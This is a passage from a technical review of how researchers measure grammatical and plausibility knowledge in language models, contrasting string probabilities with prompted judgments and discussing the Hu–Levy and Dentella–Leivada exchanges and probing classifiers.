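A model like GPT-2 can do little with a sentence except give it a probability. An instruction-tuned model can also answer questions, so researchers can ask it what they ask people, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how plausible it is. Its answers often don't match its probabilities, even though both come from the same network. Instruction tuning may also change the probabilities, since it trains the network further on a different kind of text.

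### Reading a prediction and asking for it

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares direct probability measurement with prompting. For example, to test whether a model has learned that "The keys to the cabinet" needs a plural verb, the direct method gives the model those words and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The prompting method quotes the words in a prompt, asks what word is most likely to come next, and compares the same two probabilities. The two methods would give the same result if the model could report its own predictions perfectly, but its training doesn't ensure that it can.

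They used four tasks, each further from plain word prediction than the one before:

| Task | Material | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | What word comes next? |
| Compare two words | The 395 DTFit pairs, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview | Which word is more likely? |
| Judge one sentence | 735 pairs that differ in grammar | Is this a good English sentence, yes or no? |
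| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2? |

Each question had three wordings. The models were three instruction-tuned Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The direct method nearly always did best, though exceptions included the larger OpenAI models on the word comparison. The link between answers and probabilities generally weakened as the task and the wording moved further from word prediction.

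The third task favored the direct method, which only had to rank the two sentences of a pair, while the prompted model had to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other in separate prompts. The fourth task removed this difference by putting both sentences in one prompt. Every model that had done better than chance improved, and the direct method usually still did better. But Hu and Levy tested only a few models, gave them no worked examples, and left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them.

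Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They compare this to the linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). A model's probabilities would correspond to competence and its answers to performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against excusing models' errors in this way. A tired or hurried person can correct an error given more time, but extra time changes nothing for a model, because its weights and the preceding text fix its prediction.

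### Eighty sentences, ten times each

The disagreement became a public dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each of 80 sentences, which gave 800 answers per model. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including nested clauses and the order of adjectives, and half were ungrammatical.

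| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% |

A model that always answered "yes" would score 50 percent. Davinci-003 was almost always right about the grammatical sentences but right about only 8 to 19 percent of the ungrammatical ones, so its answers mostly reflected a bias toward "yes". None of the three models did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty native speakers answered the same question by pressing one of two keys and were far more accurate on those sentences. Their answers also became more accurate and consistent with repetition, while the models' did not.

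The models also changed their answer from one repetition to the next roughly 18 to 26 percent of the time. Dentella and colleagues treat this as evidence that the answers do not follow a rule. But they ran the models at their default settings, which pick words partly at random, so a model that always gave "yes" a probability of 0.87 would switch answers about 23 percent of the time. Dentella and colleagues respond that randomness should affect only the wording of an answer, not its truth.

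Some researchers cite the fluent text that models write as proof that the models know grammar. Dentella and colleagues' main argument is that behavior unlike a person's must then count as evidence against such knowledge. They add that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody could ever refute the claim that models have human-like language.

### The reply, and the reply to the reply

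Hu, Levy and three colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They argued that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as the grammar itself. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities of the two. Both davinci models were right on all or nearly all pairs, except those with nested clauses, where people were right only 47.1 percent of the time. The difference in surprisal also predicted how many people accepted a sentence, with the correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 reported earlier.

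Hu and colleagues also questioned the grammaticality labels. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of their own participants accepted it. Many English speakers now use "themselves" for one person, and some participants accepted every sentence that did so. Hu and colleagues attribute these judgments to real differences between speakers rather than lapses of attention.

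Finally, they gave the models the prompt that people had seen, which asks for one of two letters. The excess of "yes" answers disappeared for every model except davinci-002. The two davinci models still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often than people did.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the re-test held people and models to different standards. People had judged single sentences, while the models only had to rank two, and more than half of the sentences in the re-test were new. No single surprisal cut-off classified more than 60 percent of the individual sentences correctly. They also argued that it made little sense to compare people's answers with models' probabilities, because Hu and Levy had themselves shown that answers and probabilities differ. Finally, they objected that the re-test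 counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct choice of the letter C.

The re-test with the human prompt is the fairest comparison because people and models judged the same single sentences in the same format. It supports the critics about the davinci models, which could not answer the question reliably, but two newer models from the same company could. Leivada and colleagues quote one odd reply and do not say how many others there were, so it is hard to tell how much the scoring rule helped the models. The probability test measures only whether a model gives the better of two matched sentences the higher probability, and on that question the evidence favors Hu and colleagues. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also concludes that the minimal-pair results strongly qualify the negative findings.

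Dentella, Leivada and others found that models did badly on yes-or-no questions about short puzzle statements. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) later compared the probabilities that Llama-2 70B assigned to the right and wrong answers after each statement. The right answer had the higher probability on every item.

### Four prompts for the same plausibility

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of comparison for plausibility rather than grammar in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They used sentence pairs from EventsAdapt (a teacher buys a laptop, or a laptop buys a teacher) and DTFit (an actor wins an award, or a battle). They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, three autoregressive models with 7 billion parameters each. Because the two versions of each model share their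 original training, comparing them shows the effect of instruction tuning.

The researchers used four prompts. The first showed both sentences and asked which was more plausible. The second defined plausibility by how commonly the situation occurs, then asked about one sentence. The third asked for a rating from 1 to 7, and the fourth asked whether a sentence was plausible, yes or no. For all but the rating prompt, the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a model could not fail by replying in the wrong format.

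The table shows how often Mistral was right on the pairs with unlikely events, such as a boy tutoring a nanny. People were right on 95 percent of these pairs.

| Method | Base Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Prompt: which of two sentences is more plausible | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Prompt: definition, then one sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt: rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
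| Prompt: plausible, yes or no | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Chance accuracy is 0.50 on every row except the last, where it is 0.25 because the model had to both accept the plausible sentence and reject the other. The rating prompt may look worse than it is, since giving both sentences the same number does not count as correct.

One prompt beat the log-probabilities of the instruction-tuned Mistral, by 0.84 to 0.73. The prompt's score is no real improvement on the base model's log-probability score of 0.82, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.02. Instruction tuning seems to have made the knowledge available through a question but slightly harder to read from the probabilities. The other two models, Falcon and MPT, stayed at chance with all four prompts, although their log-probabilities were right on 71 to 79 percent of the unlikely events. Rewording "is plausible" as "makes sense" or "is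 likely" did not change the pattern.

A researcher who used only prompts would therefore have concluded that Falcon and MPT contain no information about which events are likely, even though log-probabilities give broadly similar results for all three models.

### What instruction tuning did to the probabilities

There was a reason to expect instruction tuning to help. Text over-reports unusual events, and training on what people want from an answer might pull a model's probabilities back toward what people expect. The log-probability scores show no such gain:

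| | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Falcon, base | Falcon, tuned | MPT, base | MPT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely events | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Impossible events | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DTFit | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Only three of the nine differences are statistically significant. Mistral got worse on unlikely events and slightly better on DTFit, and Falcon got worse on impossible events. Most of the loss on unlikely events came from active sentences such as "The boy tutored the nanny" rather than their passive versions. Kauf and colleagues think this suggests that instruction tuning can make probabilities more sensitive to surface features, but they do not explain why active sentences were affected more.

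The study's three models all had only 7 billion parameters. The earlier study of events found that a 30-billion-parameter version of MPT was right on 84 percent of the unlikely events, so size mattered more for MPT than instruction tuning did. The comparison with people was also limited, because people rated many sentences in a row and could remember their earlier answers, while the models saw each sentence or pair on its own.

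### A girl with a beak

A sentence that sounds absurd alone can be perfectly sensible after another sentence. Kauf and colleagues tested whether probabilities follow this, using 100 items from an earlier study of how people understand language. Each item has three versions:

| Version | Context | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The kids were looking at a canary in the pet store. | The bird had a little beak and a bright yellow tail. |
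| Costume | The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween. | The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail. |
| Odd | Anna was definitely a very cute child. | The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail. |

The researchers scored each item by the log-probability of the critical word ("beak") and, separately, by that of the whole test sentence. They then tested three predictions. Without context, the sentence about the bird should score higher than the one about the girl. Mentioning the costume should raise the score of the sentence about the girl compared with no context. It should also raise that score more than the sentence about Anna does. The table gives the range of accuracy across all six models.

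| Test | Score of the critical word | Score of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bird above girl, no context | 0.90–0.98 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Costume above no context | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Costume above Anna | 0.90–0.99 | 0.76–0.84 |

The whole sentence does worse only on the last test. The second test is probably easy because almost any related context makes a sentence more probable. The last one asks whether the right context helps more than a wrong one, and there the words around "beak" get in the way. These figures, invented for illustration, show how:

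| Part of the sentence | Log-probability after the costume | Log-probability after Anna |
|---|---|---|
| The girl had a little | −10 | −9 |
| beak | −4 | −10 |
| and a bright yellow tail | −15 | −12 |
| Whole sentence | −29 | −31 |

The costume raises the log-probability of "beak" by 6, making the word about 400 times more likely. Over the whole sentence, the costume version's advantage shrinks to 2, and slightly different numbers would reverse it. Kauf and colleagues found that the models adjusted quickly after an unexpected word. Once "beak" had appeared, they sometimes gave the words after it a higher probability in the odd version than in the costume version. Summing over the sentence therefore dilutes the large difference at "beak".

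Scoring one word works only if the researcher knows in advance which word determines the judgment. The canary items have such a word, but "The boy tutored the nanny" does not, because its words make the event unlikely only in combination. Scoring a single word can also underestimate a model that splits its probability between synonyms, so neither score suits every design.

In the original study, people judged whether each test sentence made sense to them in context, or whether it would make sense to someone who had not seen the context. The models' log-probabilities for the critical word followed the same pattern as these judgments across the three versions, with and without context. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, Kauf and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.40 to 0.51, depending on the model. When they instead asked the models whether each sentence made sense, the similarity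 was close to zero for the base models and 0.13 to 0.30 for the instruction-tuned ones. In context, the instruction-tuned models too rarely accepted the sentence about the girl in the costume.

### Larger models and better answers

Most of these prompting failures came from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, or from models released before 2023. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For two sentences S1 and S2, they computed

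direct preference = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

and compared it with the preference the model expressed under eight different prompts. When a prompt showed both sentences, they averaged over the two orders, so a habit of answering "1" could not affect the result.

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities, while models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when they answered prompts. This qualifies Hu and Levy's result. Hu is an author of both papers. Song and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models understand the prompts better.

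Although the answers were better, they did not closely match the probabilities. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. If each method were right on 90 percent of pairs, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this to about 87 percent. The two methods mostly get different pairs wrong.

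Song and colleagues then tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. If it does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as the same network trained from a different random starting point. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models about as well as its own, both for grammar and in a second experiment on predicting words. The experiments therefore found no evidence of special access, though the researchers leave open that larger commercial models might behave differently. The result does mean that a prompt measures something other than sentence probability, even when the answers are good.

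*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compared several ways of judging pairs of sentences. One puts each sentence into a template and computes the probability of the whole text. Another asks whether the sentence is acceptable and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The second is less sensitive to sentence length. Combining the two should help if they make different errors, and the paper recommends using both together, or the template alone if a researcher can use only one. Every combination of model and method did poorly when the bad sentence had the same words as the good one in a different order.

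### When the probabilities are hidden

Researchers can't always choose between the two methods. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one of its remaining text-completion models. Researchers who want to include a leading commercial model often have to ask it direct questions instead.

In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) test whether models understand what a grammatical pattern implies. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder. Each item pairs such a sentence with a correct and an incorrect conclusion, and a model is right if it gives the text with the correct conclusion the higher average log-probability per token. GPT-5's probabilities were not accessible, so the researchers showed it both versions, labeled A and B in random order, and told it to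 choose the one with the higher likelihood. They worded the prompt to avoid giving GPT-5 an advantage over models scored by probability.

GPT-5 got most of the nine patterns right, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. This difference can't be attributed to the models alone. Song and colleagues found that prompts beat probabilities for models of this size, so Llama might also have done better with a prompt, which Oba and Sugawara did not try. Asking a model which text is likelier also doesn't reveal the probabilities it assigns, since answers and probabilities agree only weakly in open models. In addition, a GPT-5 model wrote the test sentences and a language model checked that each conclusion fitted, so items that would have confused GPT-5 may have been left out. People did confirm the labels, with the majority of three choosing the intended conclusion on 96.65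 percent of a sample of 896 items.

The results for open models in CxMP are more favorable to instruction tuning. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 generally scored higher than the base versions, although both were scored by probability. Scores rose on patterns about who did what to whom, such as "bought her a gift", but fell on "let alone" and on sentences like "The harder you work, the stronger you become". The format may help explain the contrast with Kauf and colleagues. CxMP uses a statement followed by a conclusion to complete, which resembles the questions and answers in instruction training more than the bare sentences in Kauf and colleagues' study do.

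Masked models did comparatively well on the same benchmark. The larger RoBERTa was right on 67.4 percent of pairs, against 54.4 percent for a Pythia model of similar size trained on five times as much text. Neither is far above chance, and the two models differ in many ways besides their training objective.

### Asking newer models for a rating

Comparing a model's scores with people's ratings across unrelated sentences is a harder test than comparing the two sentences in a pair, because word frequency and length distort probabilities more. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on generic statements, which make a claim about a whole kind of thing, in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* People accept "Lions have manes" and reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. An earlier study had collected people's ratings of 84 such sentences, from −3 (definitely reject)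 to +3 (definitely accept).

Abassy and colleagues asked six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for ratings on the same scale. They also computed the average log-probability of the property given the kind, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 to 0.84, depending on the model. The average log-probabilities correlated at 0.39 to 0.46, and SLOR at 0.29 to 0.43. The researchers think the probabilities did worse because the sentences share hardly any words, so a score also reflects how common the words are and how often people write such things.

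Larger models did not do much better. On the 64 sentences that attribute a property to a kind, four larger models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, within the range of the small ones. Two models that reason before answering had correlations of 0.58 and 0.68. Each model gave a single whole number per sentence, which adds noise. Averaging the four larger models' ratings raised the correlation to 0.84.

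Models' ratings can also match people's for different reasons. The models' ratings depended on how common a property is and how well it distinguishes the kind, roughly as people's do, but they depended most on whether the models judged the statement factually true. Alarming properties did not raise the models' ratings, although some theories use alarm to explain why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" when very few mosquitoes do.

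In the picture experiment that Lappin describes, the stated ratings of InternVL3 and Qwen2.5 in the condition without pictures also matched people's ratings better than the open models' log-probabilities did. The older LLaVA-1.5 was the exception.

Newer models also contradict themselves less than the ones Dentella and colleagues tested. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) asked small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to rate conditional sentences, five times per question. Agreement among the five ratings ranged from good to excellent. For the smallest Llama, it was 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. The comparison with the yes-or-no answers of 2023 is loose, because these were numerical ratings of a different kind of sentence.

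Stated ratings have therefore done better than probabilities in the recent tests on unrelated sentences, but those tests used simple probability scores. The fitted corrections of Tjuatja and colleagues matched people's ratings much better than SLOR did, but nobody appears to have compared such a fitted score with the same model's stated ratings. The generic sentences are also a weak test because "Ducks lay eggs" and "Mosquitoes carry malaria" are stock research examples, and a model may have learned from that research how people judge them. The picture study avoided this problem by using sentences written after the models were trained, and the newer models' stated ratings still did better than probabilities.

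## Probability and grammaticality

Language models usually assign a higher probability to the better sentence of a matched pair, but their probabilities rank unrelated sentences poorly. Some linguists conclude from this that probabilities are no guide to what a model has learned about grammar. Others reply that the poor ranking is to be expected, given where probabilities come from. The dispute continues the exchange in PNAS over yes-or-no questions.

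### The missing cut-off

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, argue that grammaticality is a property of individual sentences and does not come in degrees. In their view, a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and speakers can tell which without seeing a corrected version. They reason that if surprisal reflected grammaticality, "a surprisal threshold should exist", with grammatical sentences below it and ungrammatical ones above.

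Leivada and her co-authors looked for a surprisal cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and did not find a reliable one. For the two davinci models from the PNAS exchange, the best cut-off on total surprisal was right on at most 60 percent of sentences, about what the models had scored when asked directly. Using the average surprisal per word, or the surprisal of the most surprising word, gave slightly worse results. They then repeated the search with 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, on BLiMP and on the sentences from the PNAS exchange, and the best cut-offs were right on 55 to 61 percent of sentences. They picked each cut-off after seeing the labels, so one chosen in advance would probably do worse.

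Researchers who use minimal pairs say they need the second sentence to hold length, vocabulary and meaning constant. Leivada and colleagues expected this answer and treat it as an admission, because people can judge a sentence without a second one. They also suggest that models could succeed on pairs without having learned any rule, because grammatical sentences are more common in the training text.

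Lau and colleagues' earlier argument against a cut-off on raw probability depends on very long or very unusual sentences, so it doesn't explain why a cut-off fails on a few thousand short ones.

### Messages and errors

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues explain the failure with a simple account of how sentences get into text. A writer first has a message m in mind, with probability P(m). The writer then either expresses it correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

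P(s) = the sum, over all messages m and both values of g, of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each message has exactly one correct sentence. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, so a message in their sense includes the choice of wording as well as the meaning. A string is grammatical if it is the correct sentence for some message, so an ungrammatical string can arise only through an error.

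They also assume that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. Call the probability of an error ε, and suppose a writer can go wrong in K different ways at each step. Almost all the probability of a grammatical sentence s then comes from writers who meant it, because few people produce it while trying to say something else:

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

Now take an ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away from s, and suppose that writers who produce it nearly always meant m:

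P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m)

Dividing one by the other removes P(m), and taking logarithms gives

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ log K − log ε

The gap within a minimal pair therefore depends on how rare the error is, not on the probability of the message. The full derivation allows for several messages that are one error away from s′ and assumes that their combined probability is a roughly constant multiple of P(m), which only adds a constant to the gap.

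The message does not drop out for a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one with different messages, m1 and m2:

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m1) − log P(m2) + log K − log ε

The table shows the results of these formulas for invented figures. One sentence in 100 contains an error (ε = 0.01), there are ten possible errors (K = 10), and people write about sleeping dogs 10,000 times as often as about sleeping ocelots.

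| String | Probability of the message | Probability of the string | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | 10^−8 | 10^−8 | −18.4 |
| The dog are asleep | 10^−8 | 10^−11 | −25.3 |
| The ocelot is asleep | 10^−12 | 10^−12 | −27.6 |
| The ocelot are asleep | 10^−12 | 10^−15 | −34.5 |

The grammatical error lowers the log-probability by 6.9 in both pairs, which makes the sentence 1,000 times less probable. Changing the dog to an ocelot lowers it by 9.2, a factor of 10,000, so the ungrammatical sentence about the dog is ten times as probable as the grammatical one about the ocelot. The grammatical sentence is more probable within each pair, but no single probability cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly.

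Hu and colleagues combined "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges" to make eight strings, three of them grammatical. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and "The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moon emerges".

The example also shows that whether a pair tests grammar depends on what the writer of the bad sentence probably meant. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter. Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings by including every grammatical and ungrammatical string one change apart, so on that count this is a minimal pair, and GPT-2 gets it wrong. Their formal definition also requires the faulty string to be a likely attempt at the same message, and "The moon emerge" is more likely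 a botched "The moon emerges". A defender of a model could excuse any wrong answer by claiming that the bad sentence was meant to say something else, unless the researchers measure the similarity of the two meanings independently.

The account also explains how language models can almost always write grammatical sentences even though their probabilities don't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which Hu and colleagues find counterintuitive. A model that matched the invented figures would write a grammatical sentence 99 times in 100, because ungrammatical strings share only 1 percent of the total probability. It would still give many ungrammatical strings a higher probability than some grammatical sentences about unusual subjects.

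### Three tests on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the account and tested them on existing collections of sentence pairs. The English pairs came mainly from BLiMP and from SCaMP, a larger set divided into plausible and implausible halves. They scored these with the smallest GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They scored about 75,000 Chinese pairs with a Chinese GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Chinese version of Llama 3. All four models were base models.

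The researchers first predicted that the two log-probabilities in a pair would rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message. The correlation was strong in both languages and generally weakened as the two sentences grew less similar in meaning, which the researchers measured by comparing numerical representations of the sentences from a separate model. This is weak support for the theory because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so even a table of word frequencies would give them similar scores. Pairs that differ more in meaning also tend to share fewer words.

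The prediction about human ratings is more informative. Suppose that a rating depends on how likely the message is and on how serious the errors are:

rating(s) ≈ a × log P(m)

rating(s′) ≈ a × log P(m) + b × log(ε / K)

The difference between the two ratings is then −b × log(ε / K), which doesn't depend on the message. The difference between the two log-probabilities depends on the same error term, so the two differences should correlate. Hu and colleagues tested this on 1,883 English pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs built from a syntax textbook, with ratings from 1 to 7. They dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling. One of the original pairs matched a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", which no one would write while trying to express the first sentence.

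The differences correlated in both languages. The theory also implies that the correlation should weaken as the two meanings become less similar. The English results followed this prediction, but the Chinese ones showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in similarity, that Chinese ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the model they used to compare Chinese meanings was poorer. The Chinese set is also small. Hu and colleagues divided the pairs into ten groups by similarity, so each Chinese correlation comes from about 20 pairs or fewer, and correlations from so few pairs vary a great deal by chance.

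To test the remaining prediction, they pooled the individual sentences from the English pairs with single sentences from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of examples from linguistics publications. They measured separation by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. In the dog and ocelot table the AUC is 0.75, because the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons.

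Neither model's AUC exceeded 0.75, even after correcting for length and word frequency, although the average log-probability per token and SLOR did better than the raw total. The same models were right about 80 percent of the time on the original pairs.

How far the two groups overlap depends on how much the messages vary. If the log-probabilities of the messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ (an assumption added here for illustration), then

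AUC ≈ Φ( (log K − log ε) / (σ × √2) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. With the invented gap of 6.9, the AUC is 0.84 when σ is 5 and 0.69 when σ is 10. A correction helps if it removes some of the variation between messages without shrinking the gap as much. Hu and colleagues could work out why this should happen for corrections that only subtract something from the log-probability. They found it harder to analyze the two that divide by length, which were the ones that worked best.

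The overlap alone does not settle the disagreement between Hu and colleagues and their critics, because both sides predicted it, and a model that had learned no grammar would produce it too. The evidence in the models' favor is their 80 percent accuracy on pairs. But under the theory, a model that had learned the distribution of English text would be right on essentially every well-made pair. The 20 percent of failures could come from pairs whose messages differ or from grammar the models have not learned, and the theory does not determine how many come from each.

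### Odd sentences without errors

In every test so far, the worse sentence was also the ungrammatical one. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared grammatical errors with other kinds of oddity. The researchers wrote 50 ordinary sentences and four variants of each, and measured how much each variant raised total surprisal in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

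| Variant | Example: "John was craving a glass of ..." |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | cold water |
| Less frequent | cold beer |
| Ungrammatical | water cold |
| Odd but possible | cold tears |
| Senseless | cold laptops |

The researchers reasoned that if probability tracked grammar, "water cold" should raise surprisal the most. All eight models assigned higher surprisal to the ungrammatical variant than to the less frequent one. But seven assigned about the same surprisal to the odd sentences as to the ungrammatical ones, and the eighth assigned more to the odd ones. The senseless variant raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical one in all eight models, by 2.3 to 4.7 after adjusting for the length and frequency of the last noun.

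Leivada and Montero's team compare using minimal pairs to diagnosing a trauma disorder with a questionnaire about life satisfaction. If one of two people is known to have the disorder, that person will probably report less satisfaction. But a stranger's low score is weak evidence of the disorder, since people can be dissatisfied for many reasons.

The analogy is fair, and the result fits Hu and colleagues' formula. Hardly anyone wants to say something about a glass of cold laptops, so P(m) is tiny, and the formula sets no limit on how far an unlikely message can lower a sentence's probability. If the laptop message were 100,000 times less likely than the one about water, surprisal would rise by 11.5, compared with 6.9 for the invented error above. The experiment therefore shows that a large gap in surprisal need not come from a grammatical error. Hu and colleagues accept this, which is why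 they insist on matching the messages.

The models may also have found ungrammatical phrases such as "water cold" less improbable than other errors, because Spanish puts most adjectives after the noun and several of the models had learned from text in many languages. Leivada and Montero's team acknowledge this, and also that they tested only one type of violation in each condition. They concede that the models distinguish well-formed from ill-formed sentences to a good degree, but attribute this to the unfamiliar patterns in ill-formed sentences rather than to knowledge of rules. They call for other methods, including studying models' internal representations.

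### Classifiers that read the network's internal states

Two research teams took up that approach in 2026. They looked for grammaticality in a network's internal numbers, as others had done for plausibility.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the numbers a language model computes at a sentence's last token, which is usually the full stop. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability that the sentence is grammatical. They trained it on 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books, along with a damaged copy of each, made by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighboring words. One damaged sentence reads "What his , Nelly?" An AI model that checked a sample rated about 94 percent of the originals acceptable and about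 94 percent of the damaged copies unacceptable.

The classifier was trained without linguists' examples. Wang and her co-authors tested it on BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, a set of sentences written to test particular constructions. They compared it with the average log-probability per token, using six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives 95 percent intervals for two of the models. The classifier for OLMo 3 gained least on BLiMP and CoLA.

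| Test | Llama 3.1 (8B), log-probability | Llama 3.1 (8B), classifier | OLMo 3 (7B), log-probability | OLMo 3 (7B), classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| BLiMP, unpaired (AUC) | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, unpaired (AUC) | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, unpaired (AUC) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

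On BLiMP, the classifier's advantage was larger on unpaired sentences than on pairs. Hu and colleagues' account predicts this if the classifier partly ignores the message, because differences in message spoil the comparison of unrelated sentences. The advantage also varied by type of error. For Llama 3.1, the classifier raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 0.82 to 0.94 but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.78 on sentences that leave out a repeated word.

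A classifier trained on damaged text might detect anything strange, not just bad grammar. To check, Wang and colleagues ran it on the plausibility pairs that Kauf and colleagues used, in which both sentences are grammatical. It did substantially worse than log-probability. The classifier was trained on English but also worked to some degree in six other languages. On Russian sentences, log-probability did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.47 in the four models tested, while the classifier reached 0.58 to 0.65. On Dutch minimal pairs, log-probability did better than the classifier in all four models.

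They then tested whether the classifier was only recovering the sentence's probability. The rank correlation between its scores and the log-probabilities was only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and test, and also giving the classifier the log-probability did not consistently improve it. But the network's internal activations could explain 51 to 73 percent of the variation in probability. The low correlation shows that the two scores differ, but it doesn't rule out that the classifier relies partly on probability, since any good detector of grammar would correlate weakly with a score that mostly reflects the sentence's message.

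Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this more directly on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the simpler classifier that Lepori and colleagues had used for plausibility. It scores a sentence along one direction, θ, and a positive score counts as grammatical. θ is the average of the network's final-layer activations at the last token for grammatical sentences, minus the same average for ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim computed θ from examples in *Linguistic Inquiry* and Adger's textbook, then tested the classifier on the 67 types of contrast in BLiMP. They counted a type as a success if the classifier clearly beat one built from shuffled labels. The success rate ranged from 13 percent for the smallest Pythia model to 94 percent for the largest Qwen3 model.

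To separate grammar from probability, Li and Kim rebuilt the classifiers using grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A classifier that had learned to detect probability would then label improbable sentences grammatical and fail on ordinary test sentences. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model and rose in some. Success rates hardly changed except in the smallest models.

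They ran similar checks for plausibility. Classifiers computed from plausible sentences lost only 1.1 points on average when tested on implausible ones. Li and Kim also computed a direction φ from sentences that differ in plausibility, factual truth or other non-grammatical properties, and removed it from θ:

new θ = θ − (θ · φ / φ · φ) × φ

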